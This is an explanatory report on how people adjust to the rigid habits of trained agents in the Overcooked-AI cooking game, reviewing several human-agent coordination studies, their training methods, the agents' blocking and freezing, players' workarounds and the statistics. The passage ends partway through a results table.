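# How people work around the habits of Overcooked-AI agents over repeated episodes

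## The cooking game, its agents and what a workaround is

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game that researchers use to study how people work with artificial agents. A person controls one cook, a trained agent controls the other, and the pair share a single score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, and it has since become a common test of whether an agent can cooperate with a partner it did not meet in training. Most papers on the game are about how to build a better agent. But the players in these experiments have to deliver soup with agents whose ways of playing are fixed and sometimes awkward, so the experiments also provide evidence on how people adjust to such partners.

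### The kitchen and its rules

The kitchen is a small grid, which the person sees from above. Each cell is open floor, a counter, a cooking pot, a place to serve, or a dispenser with an endless supply of onions or dishes. At every time step, each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on what the player is facing and holding. For example, a player facing the onion dispenser with empty hands picks up an onion, and a player facing a pot with an onion in hand drops it in. Each player and each counter can hold only one item at a time.

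A soup needs three onions, which go into the pot one at a time, and then cooks for 20 time steps. A player fetches a dish, lifts the soup out with it and carries it to the serving point. Each soup takes nine interactions (six for the onions, then one each for the dish, the soup and the delivery), and the rest is walking. Both players receive 20 points per delivered soup even if one of them did all the work, so the score doesn't show who did what.

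Details vary between versions. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), players cook tomatoes instead of onions. The developers' software, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, now allows soups of up to three ingredients, so players may have to agree on a recipe. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), a rebuilt version of the game, has a setting where a full pot starts cooking only when a player interacts with it, which adds a step that a partner might leave undone. Each game, or episode, lasted 400 steps in Carroll and colleagues' version and 300 steps, which took one minute, in Strouse and colleagues' version.

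Most of the trouble comes from the rule that two cooks cannot stand in the same cell, which means they have to coordinate their walking as well as their cooking. In the version by Gessler and colleagues, the program checks where each player is heading and, if the two would collide, puts both back where they were. It also cancels any move in which the players would swap places, so two cooks who meet in a corridor one cell wide cannot pass each other. If both keep pressing forward, neither moves while the clock runs down. The rule gives neither player priority, so this deadlock lasts until one of them does something else.

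### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, and nearly all later work uses some of them. The layouts differ in how much one player depends on the other and for what.

In Cramped Room, both cooks share one small space and can reach everything. Either could make a soup alone, but each needs the other to leave room to pass. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where cooks going in opposite directions block each other. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. It is quicker for one cook to put onions on the counter for the other to pick up on the far side than to carry them all the way round, but this works only if the other cook is there and picks them up.

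The remaining two layouts keep the players apart, so they cannot collide. Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a complete kitchen, but the distances differ. On one side the ingredients are far from the pots and the serving point is near, and the other side is the reverse. Each player can work alone but has to make long walks. Forced Coordination puts the ingredients and dishes on one side of a dividing counter and the pots and serving point on the other, so the players can deliver soup only if one hands items across and the other uses them.

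Gessler and colleagues give a rough measure of how much these differences matter. For each layout, they trained ten agents separately, each only with itself, then compared an agent's scores when paired with itself and with the other nine.

| Layout | Agent with itself (mean points) | Agents from separate training runs (mean points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 |
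| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 |

Strangers score as well as twins in the first two kitchens and much worse in the other three, where success depends on both partners using the same direction of travel or hand-off. These scores come from agents playing with agents. A person plays less regularly than any of the ten agents, and an agent paired with a person can do badly even in Cramped Room.

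### The agents

The agents learn through reinforcement learning, playing many thousands of games and shifting towards behaviour that earned points. The families of agents differ mainly in which partners they train with.

A self-play agent trains only with copies of itself, so it becomes very good at playing with them but has no experience with partners who play differently. A population-trained agent learns alongside other agents, three in the 2019 study and 32 in the version that Strouse and colleagues tested. A human-aware agent trains with a model that imitates people, which researchers fit to recordings of people playing together.

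Two later methods train agents with a wider range of partners. For Fictitious Co-Play, Strouse and colleagues used a pool of frozen self-play agents saved at several skill levels. For hidden-utility self-play, Yu, Gao and colleagues (*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, 2023) added partners with hidden preferences, such as one for tomatoes, and let people explore the agents freely before playing for score.

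In most of these studies, the agent's network no longer changes by the time a person plays with it. The agent still responds to what happens in the kitchen, and some agents have a memory that lasts for one game, but nothing a player does changes how the agent starts the next game.

### Habits

In this report, a habit is a pattern in an agent's play that persists whether or not it suits the partner. Habits are not always faults. One player in the study by Strouse and colleagues described partners that settled on a role, such as filling the pot, and stuck to it. The player took the other role and found this the most efficient way to work. An agent that sticks to a role causes problems when the person has no complementary role to take or does not see it in time.

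The costly habits fall into roughly three kinds.

Blocking is the habit that people complain about most readily. Yu and colleagues collected players' comments on Coordination Ring, and the usual complaint was that the two cooks kept getting in each other's way. For example, an agent might fetch a dish as soon as a pot has its third onion, then stand beside the pot until the soup is cooked, blocking the loop when the person needs to get past. Several of the agents did not move aside for a person or take the long way round when a person blocked them, and once stuck they did not recover by themselves.

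Looping or freezing differs in that the agent stops contributing but may not be in anyone's way. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents in the game's public demonstration and found that leaving plates on several counters could bring an agent to a halt, even in Cramped Room. The agent could still reach everything it needed and was able to make another soup, but it stood in a corner, or put an onion on a counter, picked it up, and put it down again.

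The likely cause is a situation the agent never encountered in training. To test this, Gessler and colleagues started training episodes from moments saved from games between mismatched agents, while each agent still practised only with itself. Scores between agents that had not trained together rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, so much of what looks like stubbornness is probably unfamiliarity. Agents that imitate people can get stuck too. The human models in the 2019 study did, and Carroll and colleagues had to add a rule that made them take a random action after three steps in one place.

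The third kind is ignoring a subtask, where the agent keeps busy but leaves part of the job undone. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen called Many Orders, which has three pots. Most players reported that all but one of the agents they tried used only the pot in front of them and ignored the middle one, even when the player was trying to use it. The player then sees finished soup sitting uncollected.

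These kinds of habit can overlap. An agent that waits at one pot and never checks the other is ignoring a subtask, and if it waits in a corridor, it is also blocking. It still helps to separate them because they call for different responses.

### Workarounds

A workaround is a change in the person's own play that limits the harm from an agent's habit without changing what the agent has learned. The agent's immediate behaviour may well change, since it reacts to what is in front of it. For example, a stuck agent walks on when the person steps out of a doorway, but the habit will reappear at the next doorway. Getting faster with the keyboard is not a workaround, because it would help with any partner.

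A player has five main options.

The simplest workaround is to yield. The person steps back and lets the agent through, which takes a couple of steps each time. A player in the study by Strouse and colleagues recalled partners that seemed to "get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Yielding works when the agent is trying to get somewhere, but not when it is standing still on purpose, like the one with the dish beside the pot.

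In that case, the person can reroute by going round the ring the other way or using a different pot. Rerouting adds distance and requires a kitchen with a second path.

When the agent ignores a subtask, the person can also take it over, for example by collecting every soup from the middle pot. This may slow the team very little if the agent is doing useful work elsewhere.

A person can also give the agent what it is waiting for. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents use only the top pot and wait there for the person to deliver its soup, while the person was filling the bottom pot. Emptying the top pot would get such an agent moving again. The person can also put an onion or a dish on a counter within the agent's reach. One player surveyed by Strouse and colleagues liked partners that accepted items this way, because the partners moved faster than the player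 did. The player stated a preference but gave no count of how often this worked. It may also backfire, since stray plates on counters brought the Cramped Room agents to a halt, and an item left to help an agent may be just as unfamiliar to it.

Finally, a person can give up on the agent and play alone. Carroll and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a lone player can score. When they cleaned their recordings of human pairs, they discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. Over about 1,200 steps, they put that at 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in Coordination Ring and 180 in Counter Circuit, which is between two and five soups in a 400-step game. These figures shouldn't be relied on heavily, because they are cut-offs for cleaning data and the list includes one for Forced Coordination, where a lone cook can deliver nothing.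 They also assume an empty kitchen, so a person playing next to an agent that blocks the corridor will do worse.

The layout determines which of these options are available. Cramped Room has little space for rerouting, so players mostly have to yield. In Forced Coordination, the person cannot yield, walk round the agent or take over the other side's work, so they can do almost nothing except pass things across at the right moment. A study in one kitchen can therefore reveal only some of the workarounds people can use.

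### What "repeated episodes" can mean

In almost every human study of Overcooked-AI, people play more than one game. Their chance to learn anything lasting about a particular agent depends on whether it is also their partner in the next game.

In many studies the partner changes. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, each person played 20 one-minute episodes, four in each of five kitchens, and never met the same agent twice in the same kitchen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played one 200-step episode with each of six agents, and after each they rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way". Ratings like these can show that people notice blocking, but not what they would do about it in another episode with the same agent. The partner also changed in the 2019 study. Each person played with one type of agent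 in five kitchens, but Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each kitchen.

A longer game does not solve the problem. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), people played a single four-minute game with each of three agents. The researchers chose that length partly to compare how well the agents adapt during a game. Four minutes is also ample time for a person to spot an agent's habit and work around it, but that is within-episode adaptation. Because each person played each agent only once, the study cannot show whether a workaround lasts until another game with the same agent, on the same day or later.

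Other studies give people several games with one fixed agent. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had each person play 20 episodes of Cramped Room with the same self-play agent, and kept the data from 23 people. Yu and colleagues gave people fewer games with each agent. In their scoring stage, each person played 24 games, six with each of four agents, with three of the six from each starting position.

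In a few studies, people play repeated games with an agent that also adapts. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each agent, and one of the agents adjusted to its partner as they played. Players often remarked that this agent got better over the rounds.

Only these last two designs can reveal across-episode adaptation, in which a person carries what they learned about an agent into later games with it. If a player's scores rise over eight games, the player may have mastered the controls, learned the kitchen or learned how the partner behaves. If the partner changes every time, the player can't use knowledge of a particular partner in the next game, and at most forms a general expectation, for instance that agents do not step aside. If the same agent returns, researchers can look for knowledge of that agent at the start of the later game. A player who leaves the agent's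 usual path clear before the agent has come near it must have learned that path in an earlier game.

Evidence that a person has learned to work around an agent's habits requires repeated games with the same agent, but the person also gets practice with the controls and the kitchen during those games. Switching to an unfamiliar agent after the last game would help separate the two effects by showing how much of the improvement disappears. If the agent adapts too, a rising score may come from either side, so researchers have to examine the person's own moves, or replace the agent with a frozen copy and watch what the person does.

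## 2019: players learn to step aside for self-play agents

The first study that paired people with Overcooked-AI agents was about training methods. Carroll and colleagues found that an agent cooperates better with people if it has practised with a model of people. While watching the games, they also noticed that self-play agents had rigid habits of movement and that players learned to keep out of their way. They describe this in only a few paragraphs and give no counts, but it is early evidence of workarounds in this game. The way the agents learned explains much of their rigidity.

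### How practice with a copy turns into a habit

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. R(a, b) is the average score when policies a and b play together. Self-play searches for the policy π with the highest R(π, π), its score with a copy of itself. For a person who plays with the agent, the score that matters is R(π, h), where h is the person's way of playing. Training never measures R(π, h), so a change to π that would help a person but makes no difference between copies does not raise the training score.

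A simplified version of Coordination Ring, in which each cook only chooses whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise, shows how a habit forms. The cooks deliver a soup if they choose the same direction; otherwise they collide and deliver nothing. Early in training, the network chooses almost at random, say clockwise 55% of the time. Its partner is a copy, so going clockwise succeeds 55% of the time and going anticlockwise 45%. The learning algorithm shifts the network towards the more successful choice, perhaps to 60% clockwise. The copy shifts too, so clockwise's advantage grows from 10 percentage points to 20. This continues until the agent nearly always goes clockwise. If it had started at 45%, it would have settled on anticlockwise just as firmly.

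Once the pair settles on a working arrangement in a cooperative game, neither partner gains by departing from it alone, so training stops producing new situations. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with competitive games, where training keeps producing new situations because an agent earns points by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses.

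As a result, the clockwise agent has hardly ever met a cook coming the other way. It has had little practice at backing up, waiting or turning round, so when it does meet one, it does whatever its network happens to output for an unfamiliar input. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) suggest the same cause for agents' breakdowns around stray dishes on counters: once training has found a good way to earn points, there is no incentive to explore further.

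Misjudging the other player also hurts an agent more in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent prepares for the best possible opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative tree, it chooses the branch where a perfect partner would bring it 8 points, but when the partner errs, it gets 1, the worst result in the tree.

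Population-based training may not solve this, even though each agent practises with others. The population in the 2019 study had only three members, and the procedure regularly replaced the worst performer with a copy of the best, with slightly altered training settings. That copying would tend to make the partners alike. Knott and colleagues observe that such populations tend to converge on one overly specific arrangement when they train on cooperative games.

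### Practice with an imitation of people

To train the human-aware agent, Carroll and colleagues first needed a stand-in for a human player. They recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept between 12 and 17 recorded games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split the recordings into two sets and fitted a separate model to each. They used one model as the agent's training partner and kept the other, which they called the proxy human, for testing.

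Both models came from behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict which of the six actions a person took at each recorded step, given a description of the kitchen. The description was a list of 64 numbers, including the player's distance from the other cook, the nearest onion and dish, and the nearest pot in each stage of filling and cooking. The model assigns a probability to each action, and drawing moves from these probabilities makes its play more variable than a self-play agent's. The description covers only the present moment, so the model cannot learn anything about its partner as the game goes on.

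The researchers then froze this model, treated it as part of the kitchen environment, and trained the agent to score well with it. That is, the agent maximised R(π, ĥ), where ĥ is the imitation of a person. In most kitchens this did not work at first. The model could score points alone, so the agent could leave the work to it and never developed good skills. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with pure self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the human model. In Cramped Room, they started the replacement after 500,000 training steps and finished it at 3 million. Forced Coordination did not need this gradual replacement, because an agent there scores nothing unless it does its share.

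The human-aware agent also trained in self-play for a time. Unlike the self-play agents, it then had to keep scoring with a partner that did not share the conventions it had formed.

In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most of the cloned models scored about as well as an average person when paired with themselves. They scored much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so an agent trained with them in those layouts learned from a poor imitation of people.

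Before recruiting players, Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with the proxy human. The self-play and population-trained agents scored far lower with it than with copies of themselves. They struggled even to match the score of the cloned model when it was paired with the proxy. The human-aware agent scored well above the self-play and population-trained agents.

### The test with people

The user study had 60 participants, again from Mechanical Turk. Each person played 400-step games in all five kitchens with one type of agent (self-play, population-trained or human-aware). The agent's policy was different in each kitchen, so participants had only a short time to learn the habits of any one policy.

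The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. The type of agent had a significant effect on scores (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). Its lead was smaller than in simulation.

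The recorded games also give some support to the account of self-play above. Carroll and colleagues used each agent's policy to predict what the human players would do next. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted people badly, while the cloned models did reasonably well. An agent trained only with partners that play like itself is in effect relying on a bad prediction of what the person will do.

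With only 60 participants, the 224 degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated games as independent observations. Games by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than reported. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work of Carroll and colleagues, noted that the error bars in the submitted version overlapped in all but two kitchens. Another was concerned that a fixed order of kitchens could produce learning effects across them. Everyone in the user study played the kitchens in the same order, so this does not bias the comparison between agents, but it makes comparisons between kitchens unreliable because players had more practice by the time they reached the later ones.

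The result also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games: 15 with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent. Some were broken recordings or games where the person did nothing. In many others, the player mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these players, who knew their partner was an AI, were looking for ways to make it fail. With the removed games put back, the overall effect fell to F(2,250) = 4.10, and the human-aware agent's lead over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for this overall effect too, but that F corresponds to a p of about .02.

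Removing these games makes sense for measuring how well a team cooks, but it discards evidence about workarounds. A player who deliberately stands in front of an agent can quickly learn whether it will walk around them, so the excluded players may have learned more about their partners than anyone else in the study.

### What the agents did and how people responded

The clearest conflict arose in Coordination Ring. For each part of the task, the self-play and population-trained agents were usually adapted to moving in only one direction. People had no such preference and often came the other way, so the two cooks kept colliding until the person gave way.

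The human-aware agent was more flexible, but only on some tasks. It tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions to the pots. But when it carried a dish to collect a soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was standing in it, so the player would have to step aside.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent tended to wait at the top pot, so the person could either empty that pot or keep working at the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots, depending on the situation. But in one of the two starting positions its training had gone badly, and the resulting policy left most of the hard work to its partner, so a person playing with it would have had to do that work.

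Cramped Room provides the best evidence that players learned something. After picking up a soup, the self-play and population-trained agents always delivered it by going right, going down and interacting, which took them through the top right corner. Going down first, then right and down again, avoids the corner and takes only one more action. The agents used the shorter route even when a person was standing in the corner, which could delay the delivery by several steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, people worked this out during the game and made sure to stay out of the way.

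For this response, players have to predict the agent's route, unlike when they step back after a collision in Coordination Ring. Carroll and colleagues do not say how many players did this or how many deliveries they needed to learn it.

In simulation, Carroll and colleagues found a different problem with planners, programs that search through possible sequences of moves. One planner used the cloned training model to predict its partner, but it played with the proxy human, which behaved somewhat differently. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made every player deterministic, so that the same situation always led to the same action. The pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing, because neither player could vary its moves. A person probably would have broken the loop out of impatience, but no one in the user study played with a planner.

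### What a detour costs and who pays for it

An example with invented numbers shows how such a workaround can affect the score. Suppose a game lasts 400 steps and a pair needs 40 steps for each soup, with no overlap between soups. If the agent and the person collide once per soup and lose 6 steps, each soup takes 46 steps and the pair finishes 8 soups. If the person has learned to go around the agent, which adds 2 steps, each soup takes 42 steps and the pair finishes 9.

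| Situation | Steps per soup | Soups finished in 400 steps | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 40 | 10 | 200 |
| A collision in every cycle | 46 | 8 | 160 |
| The person takes a detour | 42 | 9 | 180 |

The detour recovers half of the lost points. The agent still follows its usual route, while the person walks 18 extra steps over the nine soups and has to remember where the agent will go. The team would also have scored 180 if the agent had made the two-step detour instead, so one cannot tell from the score which partner adjusted.

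The score also gives little information about when the person learned. Someone who collides in the first five cycles and takes the detour in the next four needs 5 × 46 + 4 × 42 = 398 steps, and still finishes nine soups. A player who already knew the habit from an earlier game would get the same score.

The example assumes that a collision is certain unless the person avoids it. If a collision would happen in only a fraction q of the cycles, ignoring the problem adds 6q steps per soup on average, while a detour taken every time still adds 2. The detour then saves steps only if q is greater than one third. An agent that always takes the same route is annoying, but a person can save steps by always detouring around it. If the agent often gives way, the person may do better to ignore the problem, since most detours would be unnecessary.

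### Did the players' adaptation narrow the gap?

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than in simulation because people adapt to their partner. Unlike the proxy human, people can figure out how to get an agent to perform well. This should help self-play agents most, because their conventions are opaque to newcomers and leave players more to discover. The human-aware agent already accommodates some of what people do, so people gain less by adapting to it. Carroll and colleagues offer this explanation as a guess and did not measure the effect.

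The guess fits what they saw in Cramped Room, and the arithmetic above gives a reason to expect that people would gain more from studying a rigid partner than a flexible one. But the lead could also be smaller for other reasons.

The human-aware agent may have done worse with people than with the proxy human. It had trained with a cloned model, and the proxy human was another cloned model, fitted by the same method to recordings from the same pool of players. Real people differ more from either model than the models differ from each other. Worse performance with people would shrink the agent's lead over the self-play agents, even if no player learned anything about them.

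The agents also differed between the simulations and the user study. After the user study, Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and reran the simulations, but they did not repeat the study with people. The published comparison is therefore between newer agents paired with a simulated partner and older agents paired with people, so some of the change in the gap could come from the agents themselves.

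Even if people did help the self-play agents get unstuck, they may not have learned the agents' habits. The proxy human relied on random moves to get unstuck, whereas a person can see the blockage and deliberately step aside. That general ability would raise the scores of agents that often get stuck, starting with the first collision. If people were learning the agents' habits, there should be fewer collisions late in a game than early in it, with a larger drop for the self-play agents than for the human-aware one. Carroll and colleagues report average scores for whole games, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

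Given the Cramped Room observation, adaptation probably contributed something, but how much is an open question. People can adapt without the team's score rising. When McDonald and Gonzalez later gave people 20 games with one self-play agent, the players' share of deliveries grew while the team's score stayed flat.

The human-aware agent could not have learned to make use of such adaptation, because the cloned partner it trained with never adapted to anything.

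### Unfamiliar situations or a wrong expectation of people

In their 2019 study, Carroll and colleagues attributed the human-aware agent's success to its experience with human-like play. They also considered that the cloned model might have helped by adding variety, whether or not it resembled a person. A cloned model moves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it takes the agent into a wider range of situations.

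They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet the population-trained agents had the same problems. Planners, which can work out a move from any situation, also scored much worse with the proxy human than with themselves. Still, the researchers accepted that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to test this.

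Later work has made the explanation they doubted look much stronger. Gessler and colleagues describe a toy game in which unfamiliarity alone causes the failure. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs and lights one or the other depending on the animal, so Bob can always identify the animal from the bulb without the players having to agree on anything. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and then swapped partners, the agents failed, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with everyone.

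The researchers applied the same idea to the kitchens in their experiment with saved starting moments, described earlier. They collected new moments from games between the ten agents ten times during training, and kept the total amount of practice the same as in ordinary self-play. Since each agent still practised only with its own copy, different agents could not develop a shared convention.

The gap between an agent's score with itself and its score with strangers fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring it fell only from 118 to 71. Part of the remaining gap there is because some agents improved at playing with themselves, and the average score between copies rose from 214 to 269. The rest may be because agents disagree about which way to go around the ring. Gessler and colleagues note that the ring has two equally good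 strategies, and an agent cannot learn from practice in unusual positions which one its next partner will use.

The experiment involved no people. Its stored moments came from games among the same ten agents that later had to play together, so the moments covered the situations those unfamiliar partners would produce. People create other situations when they pause, change their minds or put things down in odd places.

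Knott and colleagues had already tried something similar with human data, starting training games from moments in recordings of human pairs. They then gave the agents a set of small tests. In one, the agent stands in its partner's path and has to move out of the way. Starting games from the recorded moments improved the agents' results on these tests, but their average score with a varied group of simulated people stayed the same or fell. Training on more varied situations thus seems to fix specific failures without necessarily making the agent a better partner on average. No agent passed more than 65% of the tests, although all of them had trained with models of people, so that training does not remove the failures by itself.

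Jha and colleagues came close to running the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained agents by self-play on a vast range of automatically generated kitchens, leaving out the five standard ones. Then 80 people played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit with these agents and several others. The agents trained on many kitchens had the fewest collisions with people on average. They also scored better than ordinary self-play agents that had practised in the kitchen used for the test, though a rival method that adds randomness to the training partner scored higher still. So an agent can learn to keep out of people's way without ever practising with a person or a model of one. The partner changed from round to round, so players learning a particular agent's habits explains little of the low number of collisions.

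Of the two objections from 2019 to blaming a lack of varied experience, the one based on the planners is stronger. The population-trained agents were a weak test because three agents that keep copying the best among them do not provide much variety. No situation was unfamiliar to the planners, yet they did badly because they expected their partner to move with perfect efficiency, while human-like play was much slower. A lack of varied experience can therefore explain much of the freezing and looping, and probably some of the blocking, but variety cannot give an agent a correct expectation of what its partner will do next.

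The same workaround helps with both causes. A player who adopts the self-play agent's direction in Coordination Ring avoids the collision and keeps the agent in situations it has practised. The most effective way to work with such an agent is to move as its copy would have moved, so the player must first learn how the copy would move.

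## 2023: free exploration before playing for score

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), the method that Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent with a pool of frozen self-play partners. They differ in skill and routine, but all of them learned by trying to score points. A human player may enjoy cooking tomatoes or dislike fetching dishes, and act on that preference even when this lowers the team's score. Yu and colleagues developed hidden-utility self-play (HSP) to prepare an agent for such partners. In their user study, people tried out four agents freely before playing for score. The players described the agents' habits, and the recorded games also provide counts for some of these habits.

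### Training partners with private preferences

The problem is easiest to see in Distant Tomato, a kitchen that Yu and colleagues designed. Its two orders, a three-onion soup and a three-tomato soup, earn 20 points each. Tomato soup cooks in 10 steps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still faster to make and deliver. When the researchers trained an FCP agent in this kitchen, every partner in its pool settled on onions, so the agent had almost no experience with partners who made tomato soup. If a person put a tomato in a pot, the agent would add an onion, and a mixed soup earns nothing.

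HSP trains two players together. The first maximises the ordinary game score, R_t. The second, the biased partner, maximises its own reward, R_w, which the first player cannot see. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can increase its own reward by changing only its own policy.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is part of such an equilibrium for some private reward. They start with the partner's policy π_w, let the other player respond to it as well as possible, and then treat that player as part of the environment. They then construct a reward under which the partner more often takes the actions that are worth more to it in the long run. Under this reward, π_w(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s, is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the action's long-run value to the partner and α controls how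 random the play is.

The result applies only to players whose choices depend only on the current state of the kitchen, so it excludes a person who steps aside in the fifth game because of a collision in the fourth. HSP's training partners can represent stubborn or eccentric people, but they do not learn workarounds, and neither did the cloned human models of 2019.

The set of all possible rewards is far too large to search, so Yu and colleagues restricted it to weighted sums of game events:

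R_w = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φₘwₘ

Each φₖ records whether event k, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, happened at that step. The weight wₖ is how much the partner likes or dislikes the event.

In Distant Tomato, a partner that favors tomatoes and avoids deliveries might have reward weights of 20 for picking up a tomato, 10 for putting one in a pot, −10 for delivering a soup and 0 for everything else, including the game score. It would earn 3 × 20 + 3 × 10 = 90 for filling a pot with tomatoes and lose 10 for delivering the soup. A teammate who wants points therefore has to bring a dish, collect the soup and deliver it. The weights don't specify a strategy, so training may produce an odd one. For example, this partner could also earn 20 at a time by piling tomatoes on the counters.

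The researchers drew each weight at random from a list of two or three values. These lists allow 216 combinations in each of the three onion-only kitchens and about 35,000 in Distant Tomato. Some of the possible partners are hostile. In the tomato kitchens, for example, a partner could earn a reward of 10 for a "catastrophic placement", adding an ingredient that makes a promising soup worthless. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, generates its test partners in a similar way but always adds the game score to the private reward, to discourage sabotage.

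For each kitchen, Yu and colleagues trained 36 biased partners and kept 18. Different weights often produce the same behaviour, so they selected partners by behaviour. To measure the distance between two partners, they counted how often each event occurred in each partner's games, divided each count by the highest count for any partner, and added up the differences. If one partner puts 20 onions in pots per game, another puts in 5, and nobody exceeds 20, onions add 20/20 − 5/20 = 0.75 to the distance between them. The program started with one partner chosen at random and repeatedly added the one that increased the total distance most.

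The other 18 members of the pool came from maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), a variant of FCP that gives its partners a bonus for varied play. They were six policies, each saved at several stages of training. The final agent trained for 100 million steps with partners drawn at random from all 36. Its network has a memory of the current game, so the agent can infer the partner's intentions from earlier moves.

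Both the filtering and the MEP partners helped when Yu and colleagues paired agents with the human models from the 2019 study. Without filtering, the pool was larger, but the agent's score fell from about 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring and from 107 to between 80 and 89 in Counter Circuit. Without the MEP partners, the Counter Circuit score fell to between 94 and 100.

In Distant Tomato, the researchers also directly rewarded cooperation on tomato soup. During the final training, an agent received a bonus for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes, and a penalty for starting a tomato soup itself. All the methods compared used these rewards. The agents trained without biased partners still did not learn to help with tomato soup, presumably because their partners hardly ever started one, so the bonus was rarely available.

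### The two stages of the user study

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30 and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens: Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit, Distant Tomato and Many Orders. More than 90% of the volunteers had never played Overcooked. Each person played with four agents: FCP, MEP, HSP and TrajDiv. TrajDiv's training rewards the partners in its pool for producing games that unfold differently.

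In the warm-up stage, people explored the agents' behaviour without a time limit. They commented on whether the agents were cooperative and comfortable to play with, and ranked them by how much they helped. In the second stage, which the researchers call exploitation, each person played 24 games and tried to score as high as possible. They played three games with each of the four agents from each of the two starting positions.

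The 2023 study separated the stages because a person who is told to score high may simply adapt to the agent. The score then reflects both the agent's ability and the person's workarounds. During the warm-up, a player could insist on tomatoes or block a passage to see what the agent would do. The experiment thus allowed this kind of behaviour, whereas in the 2019 study Carroll and colleagues had removed many games in which people got in the agent's way.

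Yu and colleagues treated players' feedback as the most important measure, because someone with a strong preference may score poorly even with a helpful partner. They also examined the agents' behavior in the scored games, for the same reason they had added the warm-up.

With this design, people probably knew something about the agents before the first scored game. That game is therefore not a clean baseline, because players could already have been using workarounds they found in the warm-up. The warm-up was probably short. The session was meant to last around 30 minutes, so if the scored games took about a minute each, only six minutes remained for exploring, commenting on and ranking four agents. The description of the procedure omits the order of the scored games and whether players could tell which agent they had. A player who did not recognise the agent would have had to identify its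 habits again before using what they had learned.

The researchers also slowed the agents by inserting seven idle steps before each move. In earlier trials, players had felt uncomfortable when the agent was much faster than they were, since they could contribute little to the score. At the slower speed, the player's choices matter more, and the player has more time to see where the agent is going. But the agent also takes longer to clear a corridor. The results therefore may not apply at full speed, where a player would have less time to work out a detour and perhaps less need for one.

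### Tomato soups, the middle pot and passing onions

Players in Distant Tomato reported that FCP, MEP and TrajDiv never placed tomatoes and kept adding onions to pots that already had tomatoes. HSP added tomatoes instead. In Many Orders, players said that only HSP collected soup from all three pots. Recordings of the scored games support both accounts.

| Average per scored game | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
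|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: agent's wrong additions to a part-filled tomato pot | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Distant Tomato: agent's correct additions to such a pot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.41 |
| Distant Tomato: score when the person preferred onions | 343.65 | 325.08 | 334.73 | 340.3 |
| Many Orders: soups the agent took from the middle pot | 1.93 | 2.03 | 1.33 | 5.64 |
| Many Orders: score | 316.81 | 320.61 | 323.52 | 382.52 |

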